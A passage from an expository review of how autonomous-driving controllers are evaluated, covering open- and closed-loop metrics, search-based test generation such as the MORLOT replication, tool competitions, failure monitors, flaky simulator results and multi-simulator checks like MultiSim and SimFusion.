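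Planners have little room left to improve on this measure. The best version of DrivoR has a collision score of 99.1 and an overall NAVSIM score of 94.6, almost the same as the human drivers' 94.8. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying only the scores for progress and drivable area gave the same correlation of 0.90 as the full formula, so the collision score added nothing to the ranking of these eight planners.

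Both closed-loop measures also favour progress, since they penalise a car that stops safely before the end of its route. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), a car that arrives after the time limit doesn't count as a success either. The eight planners rank in the same order on both measures, so the rank correlations with success rate are identical to those with the other measure. A correlation with collisions or lane departures alone would require a count of each type of infraction.

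### Why SafeDrive drove worse than its score predicted

SafeDrive has the highest collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores of the eight planners. It ranks third on the overall NAVSIM score but fifth on the driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to excessive caution. They suggest a car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses little in NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light, fall behind schedule and incur penalties for slow driving.

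This could happen, but their data don't support it well. They state that the driving scores in this comparison come from Bench2Drive's own protocol, which counts slow driving separately. Slow driving could then lower the score only indirectly, for example if the car ran out of time. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which drove better in closed loop.

Alternatively, SafeDrive's advantage in avoiding collisions may not carry over to traffic that reacts, or to situations that its own earlier driving creates. A list of its infractions in Bench2Drive would show whether it mostly crashed, broke traffic rules or got stuck.

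Excluding this one planner raises the correlation between the collision score and the driving score from 0.45 to 0.67. Progress still correlates more strongly with the driving score, at 0.89.

### Waymo's study of one family of networks

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study by the robotaxi company Waymo, found a much closer connection between open-loop error and driving performance. Waymo trained 84 networks of the same design on 447,000 hours of human driving. The networks had from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, and the largest computing budget was more than 100 times the smallest. As computing increased, the networks' forecasts improved on both the measure used in training and displacement error.

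The team then trained a series of these networks briefly to drive one car along a given route, and tested them in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users followed recordings and others were learned models that could react. The number of failed scenarios $\eta$ fell with the training compute $C$ roughly as

$$\eta(C) = a\,C^{b}+K,$$

where $b$ is negative and $K$ is a number of failures that more computing would not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computing budgets is too small to establish that this is a power law. The exact curve matters little for testers, since networks with lower open-loop error also failed less often.

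This study counts a scenario as failed if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did, so a failure isn't always a safety violation. The two progress conditions measure similarity to the human, as displacement error does. The results don't show how far collisions alone fell.

The team also adjusted each planner's preference for making progress until all were about equally assertive in closed-loop simulations. This makes the comparison fairer, but a developer with only recordings couldn't make this adjustment.

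### Why error can work within a family and mislead between families

Waymo's networks had the same inputs, type of output, training objective and method of choosing a plan, but differed in size and amount of training. Increasing either probably improves many parts of driving at once, so the average error can serve as a rough measure of overall skill.

One design can have a lower average error than another for reasons that don't improve its driving. PDM-Hybrid reduced its error in waypoints that the controller never used. In a version of PDM-Open without the centre line, adding the car's past motion to the inputs raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score with reactive traffic from 51 to 38. Past motion helps predict recorded driving because human drivers mostly continue as before. In closed loop, the past motion results from the network's own plans, so a network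 that relies on it may continue its own mistakes.

The two versions of PDM-Open differ by a single input, so even closely related networks can break the pattern that lower error goes with better closed-loop driving. Changing the training method can also break it. Of the three policies in Goff et al., the one with the lowest error was worst at keeping to its lane. A developer who only makes a network larger or trains it on more of the same data has some reason to take a falling error as a sign of better driving, but needs to run the closed-loop test again after changing the network's inputs, output or training objective.

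### Forecasts of other road users

In many driving systems, a separate network forecasts where other road users will go, and a planner uses these forecasts to choose a path. The network's displacement error is the distance between its forecast and where they actually went. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested in *Closing the Loop* whether more accurate forecasts lead to better driving. They paired each of two planners with three forecasting networks, smaller versions of those networks and some simpler methods, and ran every combination on 50 difficult nuPlan scenes.

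One planner uses only the most probable forecast for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, uses several forecasts and keeps separate plans ready for different outcomes.

| Forecasting method | Average error of the best of six forecasts | Collision rate, single-forecast planner | Collision rate, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 14% | 6% |
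| Wayformer, small | 0.53 m | 10% | 4% |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR, small | 0.64 m | 16% | 2% |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 14% | 8% |
| Autobot, small | 1.20 m | 14% | 4% |

With perfect forecasts, the single-forecast planner still caused a collision in six of the 50 scenes. Better forecasts couldn't have prevented these collisions, so they must have come from the planner or the simulation. The contingency planner had only one collision with the same forecasts.

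The small version of MTR has 86% fewer parameters than the full one. With the contingency planner, it had one collision, compared with four for the full version, and the highest nuPlan score of any network. One collision changes the rate by two percentage points, so this difference doesn't show that smaller networks are safer. Across all three designs, the contingency planner had 11 collisions with the full versions and five with the small ones, but the single-forecast planner had 20 with each. The results show no sign that the larger networks' greater accuracy prevented collisions, though 50 scenes are too few to detect a small benefit.

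Displacement error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes between time steps. Autobot and the full MTR have the same average error, but Autobot's forecasts jumped about twice as much. The single-forecast planner had similar collision rates with both, but its nuPlan score was 0.585 with Autobot and 0.697 with MTR. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the planner kept changing its path as the most probable forecast changed, which made the driving jerky. The contingency planner was less sensitive to these jumps because its plans allowed for more than one outcome.

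## Test campaigns that search for violations

The correlation studies ran every controller through a fixed set of scenarios. A tester looking for a controller's failures has to choose the scenarios, and since one simulation can take minutes, can't run most of the possible ones. Many testers therefore use a search program that selects new scenarios based on the results of earlier simulations.

### A search for a road the car can't follow

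A basic search repeats four steps:

1. The program proposes a few scenarios, at first often at random.
2. The simulator runs the controller in each one.
3. The program scores each drive by how close the car came to a violation.
4. It keeps the most dangerous scenarios and alters or combines them to make new ones.

Suppose a lane-keeping network fails a test when the car strays 1.05 metres from the lane centre, and the program can change the bends in a road. A short search might go like this:

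| Round | Road | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: one bend with a radius of 120 m | 0.25 m |
| 1 | B: one bend with a radius of 60 m | 0.55 m |
| 1 | C: a left bend, then a right bend, both 80 m | 0.70 m |
| 2 | D: C with the second bend tightened to 60 m | 0.90 m |
| 2 | E: C with more straight road between the bends | 0.50 m |
| 3 | F: D with less straight road between the bends | 1.15 m |

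The sixth road, F, causes a violation. The program found it by following the change in deviation from road C to road D, which it couldn't have done with only yes-or-no verdicts. A random generator might also have drawn road F, but it wouldn't have used the results from the earlier roads that passed.

Searching for violations works only if similar roads produce similar deviations and the score rises as a violation gets closer. Flaky tests, whose results change when repeated, can also misdirect the search.

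A tester with several requirements can use a many-objective search, which scores each requirement separately. Once the search finds a scenario that violates one requirement, it concentrates on the others. MOSA is a many-objective search from general software testing, and FITEST extends it to test self-driving cars.

### How the collision sensor changed MORLOT's result

These searches fix the whole scenario before the drive starts. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presented MORLOT, a tool that changes the scenario during the drive. MORLOT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a high reward.

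The team tested TransFuser, then the highest-ranked public system on the CARLA simulator's leaderboard. TransFuser is a neural network that plans a path from camera and laser-scanner data. It drove a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, each with a car in front and a pedestrian nearby. At every time step, MORLOT could make one small change, such as raising the front car's throttle by 0.1 or thickening the fog.

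MORLOT searched for violations of six requirements by TransFuser: staying in its lane, not hitting the car in front, not hitting a pedestrian, not hitting a fixed object, arriving in time, and obeying traffic lights. For the collision requirements, the reward was $1/d$, where $d$ is the scaled distance to the other object, and 1,000,000 on contact.

Each method had four hours per route, enough for about 50 simulations, and the team repeated the experiment 10 times. With MORLOT, TransFuser hit the car in front in all 10 runs on the straight road, all 10 on the left turn and two on the right turn. Random changes, MOSA and FITEST never caused such a collision. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the car in front well enough to cause such a collision.

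Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with 20 runs per method and route, which took 720 hours of computing. They found an initially undocumented setting in the original code that controlled how the software detected violations. By default, random testing relied on calculated distances alone, so a collision counted only if the distance fell to zero. In most collisions that the simulator's contact sensors registered, the distance came close to zero but didn't reach it. MORLOT didn't have this problem because its code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor registered contact.

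The replication ran random testing both ways. These are the average numbers of violations per four-hour run:

| Route | Violations counted | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | All six requirements | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Straight | Collisions with the car in front | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Left turn | All six requirements | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
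| Left turn | Collisions with the car in front | 9.60 | 9.20 | 0 |
| Right turn | All six requirements | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |
| Right turn | Collisions with the car in front | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |

Without the sensors, random testing did as badly as in the original study. With the sensors, it matched MORLOT, with no significant difference in the number of requirements violated on any route. Random testing had caused collisions with the car in front all along, about nine per run on the left turn, but the software hadn't counted them.

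Giamattei and colleagues didn't rerun MOSA or FITEST. The same setting may also have kept those programs from detecting collisions, so the original comparison is weak evidence about how well they work.

### What MORLOT failed to learn

MORLOT uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. The table is useful only if the same states come up again. Ul Haq and colleagues describe rounding the speeds and placing the cars on a coarse grid, but the replication found that the code stored 19 unrounded values for each state. The table grew almost in proportion to the number of steps because MORLOT hardly ever returned to a state already in the table.

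After violating the easy requirements, MORLOT spent the rest of its time searching for collisions with traffic signs and other fixed objects, because getting close to them earned a fairly high reward. TransFuser never hit one in either study.

In an extension of the study, Giamattei and colleagues replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that can apply what it has learned to similar states. They gave it a single target, collisions with the car in front, but kept MORLOT's reward, which counts closeness as well as contact. The contact sensors were on for every method. Over 20 four-hour runs per route, the DQN caused about twice as many of these collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. All three differences were statistically significant. Q-learning with the same single target still did no better than random testing.

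A graded measure can mislead a search, as it did on the left turn. The DQN learned to steer the front car to shrink the gap to TransFuser's car, which raised the reward at every step. This led to collisions on the right-turn route, but on the left turn the cars only got closer. Random changes mostly left the front car going straight, and it ran into an obstacle at the start of the bend and blocked TransFuser's lane. The replication suggests using an estimated probability of collision as the reward instead, since this also accounts for the cars' speeds.

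In most of the failures in the extension, the front car hit an obstacle and stopped with its tail in the lane, and TransFuser failed to avoid the car. Because these collisions were so alike, a developer learns little more from 10 of them than from one.

### Variety and validity in the tool competitions

Since 2021, a workshop on search-based software testing has held competitions for tools that generate difficult roads. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reports on the fourth edition, in which three tools each had three hours per run to make a car leave its lane in the BeamNG.tech simulator. The two drivers under test were BeamNG.AI, the simulator's own rule-based software, which knows the shape of the road in advance, and a steering network based on NVIDIA's DAVE-2.

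| Tool | Failures of BeamNG.AI | Failure groups reached | Failures of DAVE-2 | Failure groups reached | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 24% | 16.8 | 96% | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 26% | 2.3 | 35% | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 15% | 3.0 | 13% | 0.13 |

On average over six runs, OptAngle found more than three times as many failures of BeamNG.AI as either of the other two methods, but it ranked last because its failures were so similar to one another.

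To measure variety, the organisers described each failure by four features of the 30 metres of road before and after it: the number of directions the road covers, its sharpest bend, the variation in steering and the car's average position in the lane. An algorithm then sorted the failures of all the tools into groups. The final score depends partly on how many groups a tool reached and how evenly its failures were spread among them. Half of the score comes from a second measure, which *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a year earlier. This measure divides the range of each feature into 10 intervals, giving 10,000 possible combinations, and counts how many of them a tool's failures cover.

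Failures that differ in these features may still have the same cause. For example, a network that steers too late may leave the lane on both a sharp left bend and a long right one. The two failures would belong to different groups, although one improvement might prevent both.

The failure counts for the two drivers aren't comparable, because the organisers gave them different speed limits and failure thresholds. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h and failed only when more than 85% of the car was outside the lane. DAVE-2 drove at up to 25 km/h and failed when more than 10% was outside.

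A failure also has to come from a valid scenario. In these competitions, a road may not cross itself, leave a 200-metre square or contain bends that are too sharp. In 2023, the tool WOGAN generated the most roads for BeamNG.AI, 736 per run, but only 54% of them were valid. CRAG generated 278, of which 96% were valid, and found nearly twice as many failures as WOGAN.

The rule against sharp bends matters because a car can only take a bend so fast. Birchler and colleagues give the highest safe speed on a flat road as

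$$v = \sqrt{\mu\,r\,g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $r$ the radius of the bend and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car travelling at 70 km/h needs a radius of at least 48 metres. If a network controls only the steering and the speed stays at 70 km/h, the car will slide off a tighter bend whatever the network does. Like an unavoidable collision, such a failure is no evidence against the controller.

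### Predicting failures from the shape of the road

A search makes better use of simulations, but it still has to run every scenario it proposes. Predicting the result in a way that takes little computation would let a tester skip some of them. The Luxembourg team looked for reliable rules about when an open-loop test is enough and found none. SDC-Scissor, a tool by Birchler and colleagues, learns from earlier simulations which road features, such as bends, tend to go with failures. It uses neither camera frames nor the controller's outputs.

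The tool's logistic model, which gave the most stable results, correctly predicted the outcome of 70% of tests. Of the tests it selected, 65% failed, and it selected 80% of all the failing tests. These figures imply that nearly half of the roads caused a failure. Out of 100 tests, the tool would select about 59, of which 38 would fail, and skip the other 41, including about 10 that would fail. In the team's own assessment of the savings, the tool skipped 50% of the unnecessary tests, somewhat fewer than these figures imply.

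By the same calculation, SDC-Scissor raises a false alarm on about 39% of safe roads. If a better controller failed on only five roads in 100 and these rates stayed the same, the tester would run about 41 simulations to find four failures and would miss the fifth. That still avoids more than half of the simulations, but a missed failure matters more when there are so few.

The tool did worse when it learned from one driving program and made predictions for another, so a tester might need new training data after a major change to the controller. An earlier 2021 draft by Birchler and colleagues reported an accuracy of up to 93.4%, which suggests that accuracy depends on the choice of tests and models. The later version also found a limit to how well road features can predict failures, even with added features and more careful tuning.

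Neither driving program in the study was a neural network. Both planned their driving from the exact shape of the road, and the weather was always sunny. A camera-based network can also fail because of a shadow or a faded line, which a description of the road's shape does not include.

Later tools do better on this kind of task. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them on SensoDat, a collection of 32,580 simulated road tests with known results. The best tool was ITS4SDC. 80% of the tests it selected failed, compared with 38% for random selection, and it needed 42% as much simulation time per failure as random selection did.

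The competition didn't score the tools on how many failures they missed, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Each test set contained about 180 tests, of which nearly 70 failed. ITS4SDC selected 68 tests, about 55 of them failures, so it found roughly 80% of all failures and raised false alarms on about 12% of the safe roads. Another entrant, the DRVN Tool, found only about 15% of the failures because it selected just 14 tests per set. The share of its selected tests that failed (74%) was almost as high as for ITS4SDC.

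The 2026 competitions asked for an order instead of a selection, with the failing tests as early as possible. Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026), in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, scored each order by the average percentage of faults detected:

$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{TF}_i}{n\,m}+\frac{1}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tests, $m$ the number that fail and $\mathrm{TF}_i$ the position of the $i$-th failing test. A random order scores 0.5 on average. A perfect order scores $1-m/(2n)$, which is 0.81 if 38% of the tests fail.

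RoadFury scored 0.80, EagleSemble 0.78, RTE4SDC 0.77 and KSERESNET 0.62. The tests again came from SensoDat, so if the share of failures was similar to 2025, the best tools ordered the tests almost perfectly. With RoadFury, the first failure came after 52 seconds of simulation on average, compared with 146 seconds for a random order. The last failure came after 3,273 seconds, compared with 5,781. A tester could therefore stop well before the end, but a few failures would still turn up late.

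These scores may be too favourable. The dataset dates from 2024, and RTE4SDC was already trained when it was submitted, so some tools may have learned from the same tests they later had to order. EagleSemble also produced a valid order for only 521 of 3,600 test sets, and its score covers only those. The score of ITEP4SDC, the only entrant in a second 2026 contest, has the same limitation. Gullu, Shah and Pfahl (2026) explain in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* that the tool estimates the risk of failure from a road's curvature, angles and lengths. It scored 0.79, but Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues (2026) report in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* that it failed on 35,659 of 41,600 test sets.

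### Warnings a few seconds ahead

Other signals that take little compute come from the network or its camera images during the drive. A warning a few seconds before a violation can't save much simulation time, because the simulation is already running. However, it could help a tester choose which recorded scenes to simulate, and it could trigger the brakes in a real car.

One such signal is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to redraw it. The monitor SelfOracle trains an autoencoder on the same images as the driving network. The autoencoder redraws unfamiliar images badly, so SelfOracle raises an alarm when the error is large. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the main criticism of this method, which is that the autoencoder has no information about what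 happens inside the driving network, and an image can be unfamiliar to one network but easy for the other.

The driving network's own uncertainty is a more direct signal. Monte Carlo dropout estimates it by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs differ. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this on the planner UniAD by calculating how often a randomly chosen dangerous plan had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen safe one. The result was 64% on recorded drives and 50% in closed-loop simulation, which is no better than chance. Because the simulation had only 14 scenes, the true closed-loop figure could be from about 41% to 63%.

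The team's own monitor, RiskMonitor, did much better, with 90% on the recordings and 87% in simulation. It learns from earlier plans to predict which plans will end in a collision. The better of its two versions also compares the planned path with the planner's forecasts for every other road user.

Detection rates are of little use without the number of false alarms. The table gives the range for RiskMonitor over four planners on recorded drives. The other row comes from *BATON* (2026), which tested how well models predict from real driving data whether a driver is about to take over from the assistance system.

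| Monitor | Event to predict | Events detected | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in *BATON* | The driver takes over | 28% | 1 |
| RiskMonitor | The planned path comes too close to a road user | 34–54% | 30 |
| RiskMonitor | The same | 71–84% | 120 |

Neither a driver takeover nor a collision as RiskMonitor defines it is a safety violation. Drivers also take over for reasons other than danger, and RiskMonitor counts a plan as a collision if it comes within a metre of another road user's actual position in the next three seconds. Under this very broad definition, the four planners produced a new collision every 26 to 45 seconds. Xiong and colleagues had only 50 minutes of test recordings, too little to measure the monitor's performance at one false alarm per hour.

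Filtering alarms over time can remove many false ones. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor for risky situations on 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA. The unfiltered monitor raised an alarm in 8.29% of frames, or about two and a half minutes. A filter that ignored brief changes cut this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds. Such a filter can also delay a correct alarm, which matters if the whole warning lasts only three seconds.

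Xiong and colleagues also let RiskMonitor stop the car in a closed-loop simulator. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% when an alarm triggered full braking to a standstill. A simple rule that braked when the planned path overlapped another road user's forecast position reduced it to 33.3%. All the scenarios were dangerous, so needless braking carried no penalty, and a monitor that raised too many alarms could have done well.

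NAVSIM's score includes progress, so needless caution lowers it. *Centaur* (2025) tested several uncertainty measures on that benchmark, and the best one flagged 62.8% of the frames in which the planner was about to fail. But switching to a cautious backup plan whenever uncertainty was high lowered the planner's overall score, and the measures that flagged more failures lowered it further.

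## Whether the verdict holds in a second run, another simulator or a real car

A search for violations, or a comparison between open- and closed-loop tests, relies on the simulator's verdicts being right. A simulator can produce a violation that wouldn't happen on a road, miss one that would, or produce one that would have a different cause on a road. Testers look for these errors by repeating the run, moving the scenario to another simulator or driving a physical car.

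### Ten runs of the same scenario

A test is flaky if its verdict changes when the tester repeats it unchanged. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common flaky tests are in CARLA and BeamNG.tech. They generated 1,000 random scenarios for each of four set-ups and 100 for a fifth, slower one, and ran every scenario ten times. To minimise variation, they fixed the random seeds where they could and made the simulators advance only on command.

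The table gives the share of scenarios that passed in some of the ten runs and failed in others:

| Simulator and driving software | Staying in lane | Keeping clear of vehicles | Keeping clear of fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
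| BeamNG.tech, BeamNG.AI in a town with traffic | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG.tech, BeamNG.AI on an empty single-lane road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

Pylot has several neural networks in separate modules and a conventional controller, while TransFuser uses a single network. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot's controller corrects small variations that TransFuser leaves uncorrected. That would explain the lane-keeping results, but two systems are too few to confirm this explanation.

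The two BeamNG.tech rows are for the same simulator and driving software, but the share of flaky lane-keeping tests falls from 66.9% to 0.9% on the empty road. The road-generation competitions use this simpler set-up, so flakiness probably had little effect on their results for BeamNG.AI, but the experiment didn't include DAVE-2, the competitions' steering network.

Variation of a few centimetres changes the verdict only when the car is already close to a limit. In one of Ul Haq and colleagues' drives, for example, the car stayed within the limit by less than a centimetre. Variation was much larger in the BeamNG.tech town, where the lane-keeping score in two thirds of the scenarios varied by more than 40% of the largest variation seen in any scenario.

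### What "a third of scenarios are flaky" means

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, tested TransFuser++, a later model related to TransFuser. They split the 25 long routes of a public CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes, ran each ten times, and classified 40 (31.3%) as potentially flaky.

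A scenario counts as "potentially flaky" if the number of violations of any of eight requirements differs between runs. These requirements include finishing in time and not blocking traffic. A scenario in which the car runs one red light in some runs and two in others counts, although the car fails every time. The 31.3% can therefore include scenarios whose pass-or-fail verdict never changed. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied most, while the number of collisions with pedestrians never changed.

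In two of the scenarios, the results varied between runs for different reasons. At a four-way stop, TransFuser++ met a red car and got through safely in one run, hit it in another, and ended up in a deadlock in a third. In the other scenario, the car drove straight through a street barrier in every run because of a software bug. It drove the same way each time, but the simulator reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. If the simulator had always reported zero, ten repeats would not have revealed the bug.

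The team also ran 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, with a different neural network. Every vehicle followed the same path in all ten runs. This makes MetaDrive's verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct. If a car stays inside the limit by a centimetre, a deterministic simulator passes it every time, and the tester can't tell from the verdict alone how narrow the pass was. Moving the car's starting position by a few centimetres between runs would show whether the pass is fragile.

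### Where the variation comes from

Amini and colleagues found that the neural networks in their study gave the same output whenever they received the same input, so the variation must come from the simulator or its connection to the driving software. Neither team isolated the causes by experiment, but they suggest several:

- **Timing.** The simulator and the driving software are separate programs. If a steering command arrives one time step later in one run, the car turns in a slightly different place. The same can happen if part of the simulator follows the computer's clock instead of simulated time.
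- **Rendering.** Both CARLA and BeamNG.tech add random noise to their camera images, so a network may receive slightly different pictures of the same scene.
- **Physics.** Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of the steps matters. In ordinary double precision, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1. When several processor threads share the work, the order can change from run to run.

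CARLA also relies on a game engine, and the developers of such engines may give fast graphics priority over exact repetition.

Closed-loop driving can then shrink or magnify these differences. A controller that steers back firmly soon removes a one-centimetre difference in position. At a junction, the same difference can decide which of two cars goes first and so change the rest of the run.

Real traffic also varies in small ways, so a flaky result can still reveal a weakness in the controller. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky scenarios and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared. Eleven showed unstable behaviour, such as the car spinning round. The other 28 showed ordinary variation, for example a car that hit another vehicle in some runs but not others. A tester who discards all flaky scenarios, as some earlier researchers did,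 would therefore lose useful evidence.

### How many repeats separate 10% from 30%

For a flaky scenario, the share of runs that fail is more informative than a single verdict. If one controller fails in 10% of runs and another in 30%, each will most likely pass a single run.

With more runs, the tester can set a cut-off halfway between the two rates and call a controller "high-risk" if at least 20% of its runs fail. If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly $k$ failures in $n$ runs at a failure rate of $p$ is

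$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For the 10% controller and ten runs, this gives a 35% chance of no failures and a 39% chance of one. The remaining 26% is the chance of two or more failures, which would wrongly put the controller in the high-risk group. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Runs | Failures needed for "high-risk" | 10% controller wrongly called high-risk | 30% controller wrongly cleared |
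|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 4 | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 8 | 4% | 6% |

It takes about 40 runs to bring both errors down to around 5%. At five minutes per run, that is three hours and 20 minutes for one controller in one scenario. Comparing two controllers when neither rate is known takes about 60 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

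Both of the studies above used ten runs. A scenario with a 10% failure rate has a 35% chance of passing all ten, so the studies probably missed some flaky scenarios. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, this check takes about 25 hours.

### Repeats during a search

Flakiness also affects search programs, which may drop a dangerous scenario because it happened to pass. Amini and colleagues compared two random searches of 1,000 scenarios each. One ran each scenario once, and the other ran each scenario ten times and kept the worst result. With Pylot, the search with repeated runs found 66 scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle, compared with 19 for the single-run search.

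However, the repeated search used ten times as many simulations. If 1.9% of scenarios fail in a single run, a tester who ran 10,000 different scenarios once each would expect about 190 failures. Repeating a scenario is a good way to measure how often it fails, but in this case new scenarios would have produced more failures for the same number of simulations.

The counts for CARLA's autopilot, unlike Pylot's, are hard to reconcile with the flakiness rates. The repeated search found 645 scenarios in which the car came too close to a vehicle, and the single-run search found none. But in the earlier experiment, the verdict changed between runs in only 66 of 1,000 such scenarios, so most of the 645 should have failed even in a single run.

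The team also trained classifiers to detect flaky scenarios after one run, using the scenario's description and that run's scores. The classifiers predicted whether the scores would vary noticeably over ten runs, not whether the verdict would change. Their F1 scores were 85% for CARLA's autopilot, 82% for Pylot and 96% for BeamNG.tech.

The result for the autopilot is weaker evidence than the 82% for Pylot. The autopilot's scores varied noticeably in at least 64% of its scenarios, so calling every scenario flaky would already give an F1 score of about 78%. Doing the same for Pylot would give at most 59%. To train a classifier, a tester must first run many scenarios ten times each. Amini and colleagues also warn that the result may not carry over to another simulator or driving system.

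### Failures that two simulators agree on

Repeating a run can't expose an error that the simulator makes every time, such as a car that turns too slowly, but a second simulator with different physics might. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, a search program that tests the car on every road in two simulators. The search favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre in both simulators, and by a similar distance. MultiSim reports a failure only if the car leaves its lane in both.

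The team used BeamNG.tech, the Udacity simulator and the Donkey Car simulator. In one example, the same network drove the same 70-metre road, which had three bends, in each simulator. It stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in the other two.

The team checked a sample of MultiSim's failures by running each one five times in the third simulator, which the search hadn't used. A failure counted as valid only if the car failed in all five runs. On average, 70% were valid. The paper's introduction gives 47% for searches with a single simulator, but its summary of the results lists the figures in an order that implies 65%.

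The comparison favours MultiSim because its failures had to be confirmed in fewer simulators. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in all five runs in each of two other simulators. A failure from MultiSim had to recur in all five runs in only one other simulator, because the search had already reproduced it once in its second simulator.

The share of valid failures also varied widely around the average. With BeamNG.tech and the Donkey Car simulator, 99% of DAVE-2's failures were valid, but only 25% were for TCP, a network that combines a planned path with direct control. With BeamNG.tech and the Udacity simulator, the figures were 55% for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. A tester with a new controller therefore can't know in advance which pair of simulators will work well.

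MultiSim also didn't always find more valid failures. For DAVE-2, a search in the Udacity simulator alone found about as many as the best pair of simulators, but it also found many invalid ones, so MultiSim's main benefit there was a lower share of invalid failures. The best pair used 40% of the search budget to find its first valid failure, compared with 22–26% for single simulators. Generating the tests for the whole study took about 1,395 hours (58 days) of computing, and checking more than 6,000 failures took over 25 hours more.

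Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in the Udacity simulator could not steer as sharply as in the other two simulators, which may explain many of the failures that occurred only in Udacity. Testing in a second simulator can expose violations that result from the simulator rather than the controller.

Agreement among simulators is weaker evidence that a failure would happen on a real road. All three simulators showed a grey road on green grass in sunny weather, and two of them use the same game engine, Unity. The simulators can therefore share an error, and none would reveal that a network fails in low winter sun. Because it requires agreement, MultiSim will also discard a real failure if only one simulator models the car's physics well enough to produce it.

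### SimFusion: when a simple simulator is enough

Running every scenario in two detailed simulators takes a lot of computation. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) instead pair a detailed simulator (CARLA or BeamNG.tech) with a simple one and choose between them for each scenario. The simple one gives the driving software the exact positions of other road users instead of simulated sensor data, and runs 1.8 to 4 times as fast.

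SimFusion works in four steps:

1. It runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and notes whether the verdicts agree.
2. It trains a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's settings, such as the speed of the car and its distance from a pedestrian.
3. During the search, it uses the simple simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 80%, and the detailed one otherwise.
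4. At the end, the tester repeats the failures from the simple simulator in the detailed one.

The tests covered two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The simulators' results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Both systems are made of separate modules, so these results don't directly apply to networks that steer from camera images.

These agreement rates are no higher than chance would predict. Most scenarios ended in a pass in each simulator, and the two agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of cases. Based on the precision and recall figures in the paper, two unrelated simulators with the same failure rates would agree about 78% of the time in one case and 67% in the other.

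The paper also contradicts itself about whether the simple simulators more often missed failures or produced false ones. According to the text, missed failures were more common, but the precision and recall figures imply the opposite. Those figures also seem to be swapped between the two driving systems. The chance calculation gives the same result whichever version is right.

SimFusion still found more failures than the other methods. The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed. The surrogate method uses a model to predict a scenario's result and skips the simulation if the prediction is clear enough.

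| Test situation | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

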